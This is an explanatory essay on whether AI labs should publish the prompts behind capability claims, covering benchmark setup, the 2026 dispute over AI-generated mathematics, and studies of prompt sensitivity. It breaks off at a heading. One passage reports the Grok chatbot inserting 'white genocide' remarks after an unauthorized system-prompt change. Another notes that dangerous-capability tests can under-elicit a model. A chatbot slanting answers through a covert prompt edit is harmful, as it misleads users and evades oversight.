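# Should AI labs publish the full prompts behind their capability claims?

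## What a prompt is and what a capability claim rests on

A prompt is the text that a language model receives before and during a task. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text in reply. The prompt contains the question or problem and usually other material, such as instructions on how to answer, worked examples, or descriptions of tools the model may use. AI labs, the companies that build these models, regularly publish capability claims, which are statements about what a model can or cannot do. A lab may report that its model answered 80% of the questions on a standard test, proved a theorem, or failed to break into a computer network in a safety trial.

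Each capability claim rests on at least one run of the model on a particular text, which labs often don't publish. How much this omission matters depends on whether a different text would have given a different result. Following one question through a test shows how that can happen.

### From a test question to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An invented example has 200 multiple-choice science questions. One asks for the pressure in a rigid 2-litre flask that holds 0.10 moles of nitrogen at 300 kelvin. The options, A to D, are 12, 62, 125 and 250 kilopascals. The ideal gas law gives 125, so the right answer is C. The question and its options are the task text, the part of the prompt that states the problem, and the testers then add the rest.

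| Part | In the invented test |
|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions placed ahead of everything else | "You are a careful science assistant. Use tools for arithmetic." |
| Tool description | "calculator: takes an arithmetic expression, returns its value" |
| Worked examples | Two solved questions on other topics, each with its reasoning |
| Prompt template: fixed wording with a blank for each question | "Think step by step, then finish with a line of the form Answer: X. Question: {question}" |
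| Scaffold: the software around the model | A program that sends the text, runs the calculator on request and stops after ten calls |
| Attempts: complete runs of the model on one task | Four per question |
| Grader: whatever decides if an answer counts as correct | A program that compares the letter after "Answer:" with the key |

The scaffold copies the flask question into the blank in the template, puts the other text ahead of it and sends it all to the model. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and a calculator request. The scaffold computes 0.10 × 8.314 × 300 ÷ 2, adds the result, 124.71, to the text so far, and calls the model again, so the prompt grows during the task. The model answers C, and the grader records a point. The attempt leaves a transcript, the full record of what went into the model and what came out. The testers average the scores from 800 attempts, and that average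 appears in an announcement.

The rule about the last line can determine the score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, gives no credit on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, unless the response gives its answer as "Answer:" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI attributes this to poor formatting, but a reader who saw only the score would probably conclude that the model knew very little about science.

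Testers differ on the other parts too. Epoch AI leaves the system prompt empty for every model. The official system prompt for HLE-Diamond, a benchmark of 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions, has instructions to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Other tests put instructions of this kind in the template. A model can learn both the expected format and a way to solve the problems from worked examples. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, explains that the company leaves them out to test whether models can follow directions without demonstrations.

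In longer tasks, the text around the problem can be longer than the problem itself. AA-Briefcase, a test whose prompts Artificial Analysis publishes, sets models to work on simulated business projects that run over several weeks and involve thousands of source files. The system prompt allows up to 500 steps and gives instructions for submitting the work and for giving up, with a warning not to give up merely "to escape difficulty". The task template then describes the model's computer, including the folders it can write to, the installed software, the lack of an internet connection and the 20-minute limit on any command. The assignment itself is filled in near the end. Without those instructions, a model could waste many of its steps trying to download software with no internet connection. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the score of an agent (a model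 that acts through tools over many steps) as a joint result of the model and its scaffold.

The number of attempts matters because models give different answers on different runs. Suppose the model has a 75% chance of getting the flask question right each time. Anthropic uses this rate in an example where the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A lab could honestly report 42%, 75% or 98% for the same model on the same question, so readers need to know which quantity it chose.

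Graders can have their own prompts, which the tested model never sees. For AA-Briefcase, other language models do the grading, with written instructions to rely only on the submitted files and give no partial credit. Artificial Analysis and the company Surge AI run the same set of tasks from GDP.pdf, a test that asks questions about long professional documents, but Artificial Analysis warns that their scores are not directly comparable because they run the test differently. Surge AI passes the raw document to the model provider's own file reader, while Artificial Analysis extracts the text first and adds page images for models that can take them. The two also use different models as judges.

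### What an undisclosed prompt could hide

Benchmark scores are the most common capability claims, and readers mostly use them to compare models. An undisclosed prompt can make the comparison unreliable, because it might contain worked examples that a rival's prompt lacked, or wording that the lab picked after trying twenty versions on the same questions. In 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points. It suspects a difference in settings but could not identify the source, because published scores often omit the prompt or the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is). Both figures may be accurate measurements of slightly different things. It would take experiments to show how far rewording alone can move a score (prompt sensitivity).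 *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a format for reporting evaluations that lists the prompting configuration with every score.

Some capability claims rest on a single achievement, such as a proof. If a computer has checked the proof, the theorem is true whatever the prompt contained, but readers still need the prompt to judge how much of the idea came from the model and how much from the people who prompted it. A hidden prompt could contain the key lemma, or a list of approaches that experts had already ruled out.

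OpenAI has published one such prompt in full. In July 2026 it announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture concerns networks of points and connecting lines in which no single line is the only link between two parts. If it is true, one can choose a collection of closed loops in any such network so that every line lies on exactly two of them. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* begins with definitions and the statement to prove, and then tells the model to assume that a complete affirmative proof exists. This removes the question of whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, which a mathematician facing an open problem would have to consider.

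More than half of the prompt is about how to search. The model may run up to 64 agents at once. It should start them on very different approaches and not tell most of them which approach is currently favoured, so that they don't all converge on one that looks promising but fails. Some agents must look for errors in every candidate proof, and the prompt lists errors to check for, such as a supposed loop that actually uses the same line twice. The model must spend at least eight hours on the problem before it considers stopping. It may search the web for standard theorems but not for a solution.

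Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reduced the prompt to telling the AI not to give up. The prompt does repeat that instruction several times, but it also contains a fairly detailed plan for managing a research team, and it lists broad families of approach without specifying which one will work. Readers can check this because the text is public, but they can't tell from the text which instructions made a difference. To find out, someone would have to run the model again with parts of the prompt removed.

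An achievement can also rest on several prompts, with a person intervening between them. When OpenAI published its *First Proof submissions*, a set of proof attempts, in February 2026, it supplied prompt patterns meant to simulate its staff's manual exchanges with the models. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a line from the prompts behind Anthropic's discovery of cryptographic weaknesses in the summer of 2026, "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit", where "again" suggests that somebody had already pushed the model once. Willison (2026) also points out that OpenAI said each of ten mathematical results cost it less than $2,000, but not how many other problems it had spent the same sum on without success, a number that no prompt would reveal.

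When testers report that a model cannot do something dangerous, the suspicion is that the prompt helped the model too little, rather than that hidden text helped it, as with a score or a proof. Such a finding is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it, meaning the effort to get the model's best performance through better prompts, a better scaffold, more computing power or extra training. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but to show that it can't, testers have to make it plausible that no reasonable prompt would have worked.

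Suppose a lab reports that a model failed in all 20 attempts to break into a simulated company network. The prompt may not have mentioned a tool that was available on the machine. The scaffold may have cut the model off after ten steps. The system prompt may still have contained an instruction to refuse hacking requests, in which case the test measured whether the model followed that instruction, not whether it could break in. Any of these could produce a score of zero. Anthropic advises people who build tests that when a leading model never succeeds over many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task, not an incapable model. In its example, from an audit of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader checks only one folder. This advice concerns tests in general, so it does not show that any lab's safety findings are mistaken,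 but it gives outsiders a reason to want the prompts behind a score of zero at least as much as those behind a record score.

### Evaluation prompts and product system prompts

Some of the best-known calls for prompt disclosure concern the system prompts of consumer products, not the prompts used in evaluations. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to answer unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) includes a statement from xAI blaming an unauthorized change to the chatbot's prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish its system prompts from then on. *Make The Prompt Public*, an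 essay by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, urged other companies to do the same, with dangerous passages blacked out if necessary, because a public prompt makes it harder for an employee or an owner to slant a chatbot's answers unnoticed. Monitoring a product in this way requires a new copy of the prompt whenever the company changes it, whereas an evaluation prompt records how one past result was produced. Grok's system prompt would not let anyone rerun a benchmark on the underlying model, because the testers may have used other instructions or, like Epoch AI, none, and a benchmark's template would not have exposed the change to Grok.

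### The question and the main answers

"Labs should publish their prompts" can therefore mean different things. Labs might release only the system prompt and template, everything the model received, or whole transcripts. They might do this for every score in a launch announcement, or only for proofs and safety findings. They might release the text to the public, or to a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement. They might release it with the claim, or years later, once the test is no longer in use.

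AI labs have no settled custom for what to publish with a capability claim. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge. OpenAI's practice varied within a few months. In July 2026 it released the full prompt for the cycle double cover problem. In October it posted hundreds of further results, and *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* listed ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on attempted problems, but did not mention prompts.

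One answer is that labs should publish the full prompt with every claim. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from a group advising on AI and mathematics, calls for this with mathematical results. Another answer is that there is little to publish, because a strong model needs hardly more than the problem itself. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's remark that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which lends this view some support. A third view is that the prompt is useful, but only to a limited extent without the scaffold, the grader, the number of attempts and access to the model. Some would release templates and settings but keep the test questions private, since published questions can end up in the training data of later models (contamination). For tests of dangerous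 abilities, where the task text may itself be hazardous, labs could show the full prompt only to vetted outsiders.

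## The case for publishing prompts and the 2026 dispute over AI mathematics

In September 2026 a group of mathematicians asked AI labs to publish the prompts behind their models' mathematical results. A week later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with prompts for at most ten of the results. The dispute over that release is a good test of the case for publishing prompts, because the results are important and little is public about how the model found them.

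The mathematicians' request came after a summer of announcements. At the start of August OpenAI posted solutions to ten problems that, by its account, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It supplied computer-checkable proofs, a paper, and a document in which the model reconstructs, from reasoning that OpenAI kept private, how the proofs were developed. Willison wanted to see the prompts as well. On September 8 the company announced that a newer model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents, took 88 hours and shared a detailed proof. On September 21, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory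 Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it gave no details of the solutions.

### The advisory group's recommendations

The advisory group named in the title of that announcement has nine members. One of them, Martin Hairer (2026), a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London, answered suspicions about the group the day after the announcement in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. He concedes that the idea came from OpenAI, which was responding to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a protest statement that nearly 8,000 mathematicians have endorsed. But he says that no lab pays the members or takes part in their conversations, and that apart from confidentiality requirements they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. The Institute for Advanced Study in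 Princeton provides their technical support.

The group asked mathematicians how labs should release results, using OpenAI's unexplained announcement as the example, and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on September 29 as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* and reported that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported them. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey. The number of replies is good evidence that mathematicians care about the issue, but it doesn't show that every respondent wants labs to publish prompts.

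The recommendations begin with an objection to the whole practice: the group wants labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outside researchers can't use. The rest is advice for labs that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group wants the usual customs to apply, which means posting a preprint, submitting to a journal and giving talks. It doesn't ask for prompts in this case. It asks for them when the people who prompted the model do not understand what came out. The lab should then publish, for each result:

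- the name of the model
- the prompts
- the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which may be in summary
- the time taken
- the estimated cost of the computing

The group also strongly encourages labs to release the model's initial output, before anyone has cleaned it up.

Colleagues can ask a human author who understands a proof where an idea came from, for example at a seminar. When nobody understands the proof, the prompt and the model's reasoning are the closest substitute. This is a reason to ask for prompts only in that case, even though a mathematician who understands a proof perfectly may still have contributed very little to it, and a conventional paper need not say so.

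The group also wants each lab to document things a prompt doesn't show, including how it came to use AI on a particular problem, how it chose its problems, and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. It also asks for citations to earlier work, computer-checkable proofs where possible, and storage in a scholarly archive that no AI lab controls. An earlier document by mathematicians, the Leiden Declaration, recommends disclosing any use of AI, according to Scientific American. The declaration raises concerns that AI makes subtle errors, and that companies may pick questions that show off their models but matter little to mathematics.

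Hairer says the group's role is purely advisory, and he expects labs to put their own spin on whatever it recommends. Jerome Buzzi, who replied to Hairer's post, doubted that advising the companies was worth the effort, since they could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards.

### What OpenAI released on October 6

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 groups, each on one of those problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had "drawn on" the advisory group's advice, presenting the recommendations as input rather than conditions. It had only a week to act on them. Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from OpenAI's announcement and from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser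 and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis published four days later.

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | "An internal frontier model" |
| Prompts | For ten results according to Leech and colleagues; none according to Scientific American |
| Summarized reasoning | For ten results |
| Time and cost | An estimate in hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service: about three for the average result |
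| Computer-checkable proofs | Complete for 42% as of October 10 |
| An archive that no lab controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while it looks into alternatives |

Two accounts disagree about whether the release included prompts. Leech and colleagues write that only ten of the proofs come with the prompts used, the same ten for which OpenAI summarized the model's reasoning. Scientific American reportedly found no prompts. OpenAI kept changing the repository in the first days, so it may have added the ten prompts after the first journalists looked, or the two accounts may differ on what counts as a prompt. On either account, at least 362 of the 372 results (97%) came without a prompt.

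For the other prompts, readers have only OpenAI's remark about a single prompt to a single agent, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports as covering almost all the results. The remark gives the number of prompts but not their contents, and a single prompt can be one line or several pages of strategy with a list of useful theorems. It also leaves open how many times OpenAI ran the same prompt before it got a proof. The computing estimate gives the claim some support, though both come from OpenAI. Leech and colleagues convert three hours of ChatGPT Pro, very roughly, into $100 to $1,000 per result, and conclude that OpenAI can't have used thousands of agents on each problem as it did for Navier–Stokes.

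The word "almost" matters too, because one of the exceptions is among the most important results. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have tried to prove for over 150 years, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part (the horizontal coordinate) is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says they are all on the centre line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros with a real part above 7/8. By symmetry there are none below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. Earlier proofs had ruled out only a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI noted that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that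 it needed far more than three hours of computing. Readers therefore can't rely on the general statement about one prompt and one agent for the result that many of them will care about most.

Reactions to the release varied. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has little sympathy for that complaint but wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was more welcoming, and Leech and colleagues quote a post in which he treats the results as the most significant measure of a technology's impact in a decade. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, demanded "receipts".

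Litt's and Sutherland's responses are compatible, since someone can be delighted to have the theorems and still want evidence of how OpenAI got them. Anyone with enough skill or a proof checker can test the theorems without that evidence, but OpenAI's account of one prompt and one agent needs it because, for most of the results, the account rests on the company's word.

### What a checked proof settles

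OpenAI and Anthropic both use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author states a theorem and supplies the steps of a proof, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed logical rules. The result does not depend on who wrote the steps or how many failed versions came before.

Before a theorem is settled, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. On October 10 Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed this match for OpenAI's results in general. The quasi-Riemann result leaves little room for a mismatch, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written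 in Lean. The advisory group asks labs for a separate file that states the theorem, so that a tool can compare it with what the proof establishes.

A claim of autonomy is a claim that the model found a proof without help, and the proof alone can't settle it. Suppose two people ask a model to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always n² (1 + 3 is 4, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9). One adds nothing to the request. The other adds a hint that the next odd number, 2n + 1, is the difference between n² and (n + 1)². The hint is practically the whole proof, since it shows that each new odd number takes the sum from one square to the next. The model could return identical Lean files to both people, and Lean would accept the proof both times, so nobody could tell from the file which of them had supplied the idea.

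Experts who understand a proof can say which ideas it uses and how new they are, which is more than a proof checker does. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the proof of that hypothesis, unlike other recent AI proofs. But like the proof checker, experts can't tell whether an idea first appeared in the model's output or in its input. For that they need a record of the input, mainly the prompt.

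### What people contributed

The simplest reason to publish a prompt is that one sentence of it can contain the decisive idea. The ten results from August included a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite representation can approximate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the result connected two earlier papers. The model made that connection itself if the prompt only asked whether such a group exists, but a person had already done an important part of the work if the prompt named the two papers and asked the model to connect them. The newspaper's account appears under the heading "Take a real stab … keep going", which reads like a quotation from the prompts. Such encouragement gives away no mathematics, but a reader would want to know what the ellipsis replaced.

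The quasi-Riemann proof raises the same issue. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. The proof runs to 199 pages, and a suggestion to try combining those methods would have fit in one line of a prompt. There is no evidence that anyone made such a suggestion. But the published proof would look the same either way, so a lab that wants credit for its model has a good reason to publish the prompts.

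A final prompt can also make a person's contribution look smaller than it was. Suppose a mathematician runs a model on a problem ten times, reads the failed attempts, and works out that they all go wrong at the same point. The eleventh prompt warns the model about that point, and the model succeeds. Anyone who sees only that prompt, with its modest warning, might reasonably describe the result as one prompt to one agent, and would miss the mathematician's work on the earlier attempts. The advisory group asked for an account of how the lab came to use AI on each problem, which would help if it mentioned the earlier runs.

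People can also contribute after the run. In May 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It did not release the model's original output, so readers couldn't compare it with the published version. A prompt would not have filled this gap. Someone could give a model only the problem and repair its flawed argument by hand, and readers who saw the prompt could still think the model had worked alone. This is probably why the group also encourages labs to release the uncorrected output.

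The August document, in which the model reconstructs how it arrived at its proofs, is weaker evidence than either the prompt or the output. The model wrote it afterward, and a reconstruction can leave out a false start or a hint. Leech and colleagues make a similar complaint about the ten summaries from October. OpenAI calls them reasoning traces, but they are compressed accounts of the model's attempts.

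A published prompt is only as reliable as the lab that publishes it. Outsiders can't confirm that it is the text the model received, or that no other text preceded it. Publication still helps because it commits the lab to specific words. The claim that "almost all results came from a single prompt" is hard to disprove, but a former employee, a leak, or a rerun once the model is public could contradict a prompt published in full.

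### The scope of the claim

"An AI solved this problem" can describe results that took very different amounts of computing. OpenAI used what appears to be the same model for Navier–Stokes and for most of the October results. For Navier–Stokes, it ran 10,000 agents over 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours if all of them ran the whole time. The average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An agent-hour and an hour of ChatGPT Pro are different amounts of computing, but the gap is so large that the conversion hardly matters. Slashdot quotes a Scientific American report that the Navier–Stokes run cost millions of dollars. A reader who hears only that the model proved both kinds of theorem can't tell that a modest research budget would cover a typical October result but not the Navier–Stokes run.

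The task text also shows what the model was asked to do. Of the 372 problems, OpenAI counts 63% as fully solved and another 27%, or about 100, as solved in special cases. For those, OpenAI's staff may have asked for the full conjecture and received only a partial result, or they may have asked for the special case because it looked more tractable. In the second situation, a person had already found a part of the problem that could be solved, which is often a large share of the work in research. The prompt would show which had happened. It would also show any assumption that made the search easier. For example, OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt told the model to assume that a proof existed.

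Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected to the October release mainly on grounds of scope. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that readers did not know what the procedure was, or whether the model produced each proof in one go or through repeated rounds of checking. The system might be a step toward general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers, in which case the success might not carry over to anything else.

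With the prompt and the scaffold, readers could see whether the model received a problem once and worked on it alone, or whether Lean sent back error messages for it to correct. They still could not answer Marcus's larger question, which depends on how OpenAI trained the model. Marcus also complained that nothing was known about the failure rate. That is overstated, because OpenAI released statistics on the number of problems it had attempted.

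### Comparison and refutation

Publishing prompts would also let people compare models given the same input. Researchers who want to know whether a cheaper public model could have found one of the October proofs can get the problem statement from the paper, but not the instructions and background that OpenAI supplied. If the public model fails, nobody will know whether it was weaker or just had a worse prompt. Having the original prompt would let researchers rule out the second explanation, though the public model would probably still have less computing power.

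The ten prompts that Leech and colleagues describe would already allow such a test on a small scale. It would not be very representative, because OpenAI chose which ten results to document. It would also become less informative over time, because published proofs are subject to contamination, just as test questions are, and a model with web access can look the proofs up. A prompt is therefore much more useful for comparison on the day of the announcement than a year later, so it matters that OpenAI held back most of its prompts in October, even if it releases them eventually.

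Supporters of publication also want others to be able to refute a lab's claim. Others can already refute the theorems, because finding errors in a proof requires the manuscript and some expertise but not the prompts. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

With only the prompt, a reader could refute some accounts of how the model found a proof. If a lab says that its model worked unaided and the prompt contains the key lemma, any competent reader can see that the lab's account is wrong. Refuting other accounts would also require the model. To test whether a prompt leads to a proof, someone has to run it, and in October nobody outside OpenAI could. TechSpot's headline mentions researchers who challenged the closed model, and the advisory group had objected to closed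 models from the start.

OpenAI says that it is working to release the model responsibly. If it does, outsiders will be able to test any prompts it has already published. If the public version failed to solve a problem in a hundred attempts with the published prompt, that would cast doubt on the claim that one prompt was enough, though OpenAI could reply that the internal version was different. Repeated success would give the claim only limited support, because the model may have seen the proof by then. So while a model is private, the possibility of refutation is a fairly weak reason to publish its prompts. The other reasons are stronger, especially that prompts show what people contributed.

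### The Riemann hypothesis proof

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed the result the next day and expressed "full confidence" in it. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports the verification in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and discusses how much Alpöge mattered in a separate section.

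The announcement did not lead to any move toward publishing prompts. Alpöge chose to present only the Lean code, which runs to millions of lines, without a readable paper. According to the announcement, a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, but Alpöge later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the real one was about 60,000.

Readers have to rely on Alpöge's own description of who did what. Alpöge gives Claude generous credit but also claims a good deal for the human side. Alpöge had the two of them working on combining two quite different ideas that already appeared together in a simplified setting, and then guided them to the right full-scale setting for the combination. From there Claude took over more and more. It suggested, among other things, that for a certain sum of length X, the argument should chain together √X copies of a standard construction, a number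 that Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge admits having little mastery of the advanced theory in the later parts.

Part of the inspiration for the proof came from OpenAI. The timeline in the announcement starts on October 6 with a tool called the Stepanov determinant, which Mowshowitz traces to OpenAI's release that day, and ends on November 16 with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is broader than the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge recognized one of OpenAI's arguments as a version of a method that had worked for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, but with one ingredient missing. Much of the work with Claude then went into finding a substitute for that ingredient. Credit for the proof is therefore shared by at least one OpenAI model, Alpöge, who saw what its argument might lead to, and Claude. Since most of OpenAI's October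 prompts are unpublished, readers may not be able to tell how much people contributed to the argument Alpöge started from.

Alpöge is open about the weaknesses of this account. Claude put the timeline together after searching the record, and on the parts where Claude was the expert, Alpöge was partly paraphrasing a summary that, in Alpöge's words, "might make zero sense". Both contributors were therefore describing their own work from memory or notes. The conversations would be much better evidence, because they would show who first proposed each idea and whether Alpöge was steering Claude in the last weeks or mostly asking it to continue.

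The advisory group's recommendations call for publishing the prompts in this case. The group asks for prompts when the people who prompted a model do not understand the result, and Alpöge writes of presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. The recommendations address labs, and although Alpöge takes sole responsibility for the decision not to wait any longer, Alpöge is an Anthropic employee, used the company's model and cleared the announcement with its leadership.

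Publishing the prompts would also be harder for the Riemann proof than for most of OpenAI's October results. If OpenAI really used one prompt per problem, it could release each one as a short text file. The prompts behind the Riemann proof are one side of about six weeks of conversation, and they make little sense without the replies. They probably also contain abandoned ideas, which Alpöge might want to pursue, and remarks not meant for the public. An edited selection would be easier to read, but readers would have to trust whoever selected it. Alpöge has promised to work on understanding the argument, to speak about it and to write it up properly, with fuller credit to the people who helped.

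## How much the wording of a prompt changes a result

The wording of a prompt can change a benchmark score even when the prompt contains no hint, because some wordings get more correct answers out of a model than others. The size of this effect on the same task is called prompt sensitivity. The larger it is, the more it matters for the score that a lab keeps its prompt template private.

### How researchers measure it

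To measure prompt sensitivity, researchers run the whole test once with each of several wordings, keeping the model, questions and grader fixed, and compare the scores. The simplest summary is the spread, which is the best score minus the worst. If three templates for the invented 200-question science test give 58%, 61% and 64%, the spread is 6 points. The spread tends to grow with the number of wordings, so many researchers instead report the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average (3 points here). To see whether wording affects comparisons between models, they also rank several models under each wording and calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 if two wordings put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

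Answers also vary from run to run, so a careful test compares the effect of rewording a prompt with the effect of rerunning it. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) did this with 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% across the prompts, far more than repeated runs could explain. A model can also give stable answers to one prompt and still be sensitive to its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked the 20 most important genes from a fixed table of data. Two nearly identical prompts each produced much the same list every time, but for some models the two lists had few genes in common. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may partly have been following instructions correctly.

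### Early results

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, colons and line breaks. They tested several models on 53 tasks with ten formats each and found a median spread in accuracy of 7.5 points. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B changed by as much as 76 points. Formatting could also reverse a comparison between models. If either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in another.

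In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) did the same with about 200 paraphrases per task. On 15 of 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised that of a larger version by 46%. They also complained that the reports on GPT-4, Gemini and other leading models did not disclose the templates used to produce their scores.

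The models in both studies are weak by current standards. Both studies also used rigid grading rules, and later work showed that these rules caused part of the effect.

### How much of the effect comes from the grader

Rigid grading, which apparently put Yi-34B-Chat below chance, can also make a model look sensitive to wording, because a new template may change the form of its answers but not their correctness. Many older multiple-choice tests count the option the model gives the highest probability as its choice, instead of using the answer it writes. Other tests compare the written answer word for word with the answer key.

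Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They graded the answers both by the usual automatic rules and with another language model, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, automatic rules that simplified algebraic expressions before comparing them gave scores about as stable as the judge's.

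Better grading did not remove the whole effect. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, the hard science benchmark, it was 48%. Hua and colleagues treat this as a minor effect. That is fair for average scores, since a template that makes some answers wrong usually makes others right. It is less convincing for rankings. On GPQA Diamond, the rank correlation for the four open models was only 0.50 even with the language model as judge, so their order still depended a good deal on the template.

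In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". The success rates differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These differences cancelled out over the whole test, and the two wordings did about equally well. A capability claim about a single task isn't averaged over many questions, so wording could matter much more for one famous problem than for a benchmark score.

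The gap reported in *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) is far less dramatic than it looks, because its worst case combines the errors from many wordings. The study tested eight open models on about 20 rewordings of each question, with a language model as judge, and reports an average gap of 74.7 points between the worst case and the best. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but 38.2% in the worst case. The worst case counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly, so no single prompt produced the 38.2% score. If each of 20 rewordings spoiled a random 5% of a model's correct answers, the model would lose just one correct answer in 20 under any one wording, but only 36% (0.95²⁰) would survive all 20.

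The actual losses were larger than 5% for every kind of rewording. Adding whitespace alone made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, and splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. These percentages leave out the wrong answers that the same changes corrected, so the effect on a score would be smaller. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared their judge with human graders. They relied on another language model to confirm that each rewording kept the same answer, but some rewordings may still have changed the problem. The paper abridges one example, about the thickness of four books, and omits the measurements. Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information, which may have been right.

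### Reasoning models

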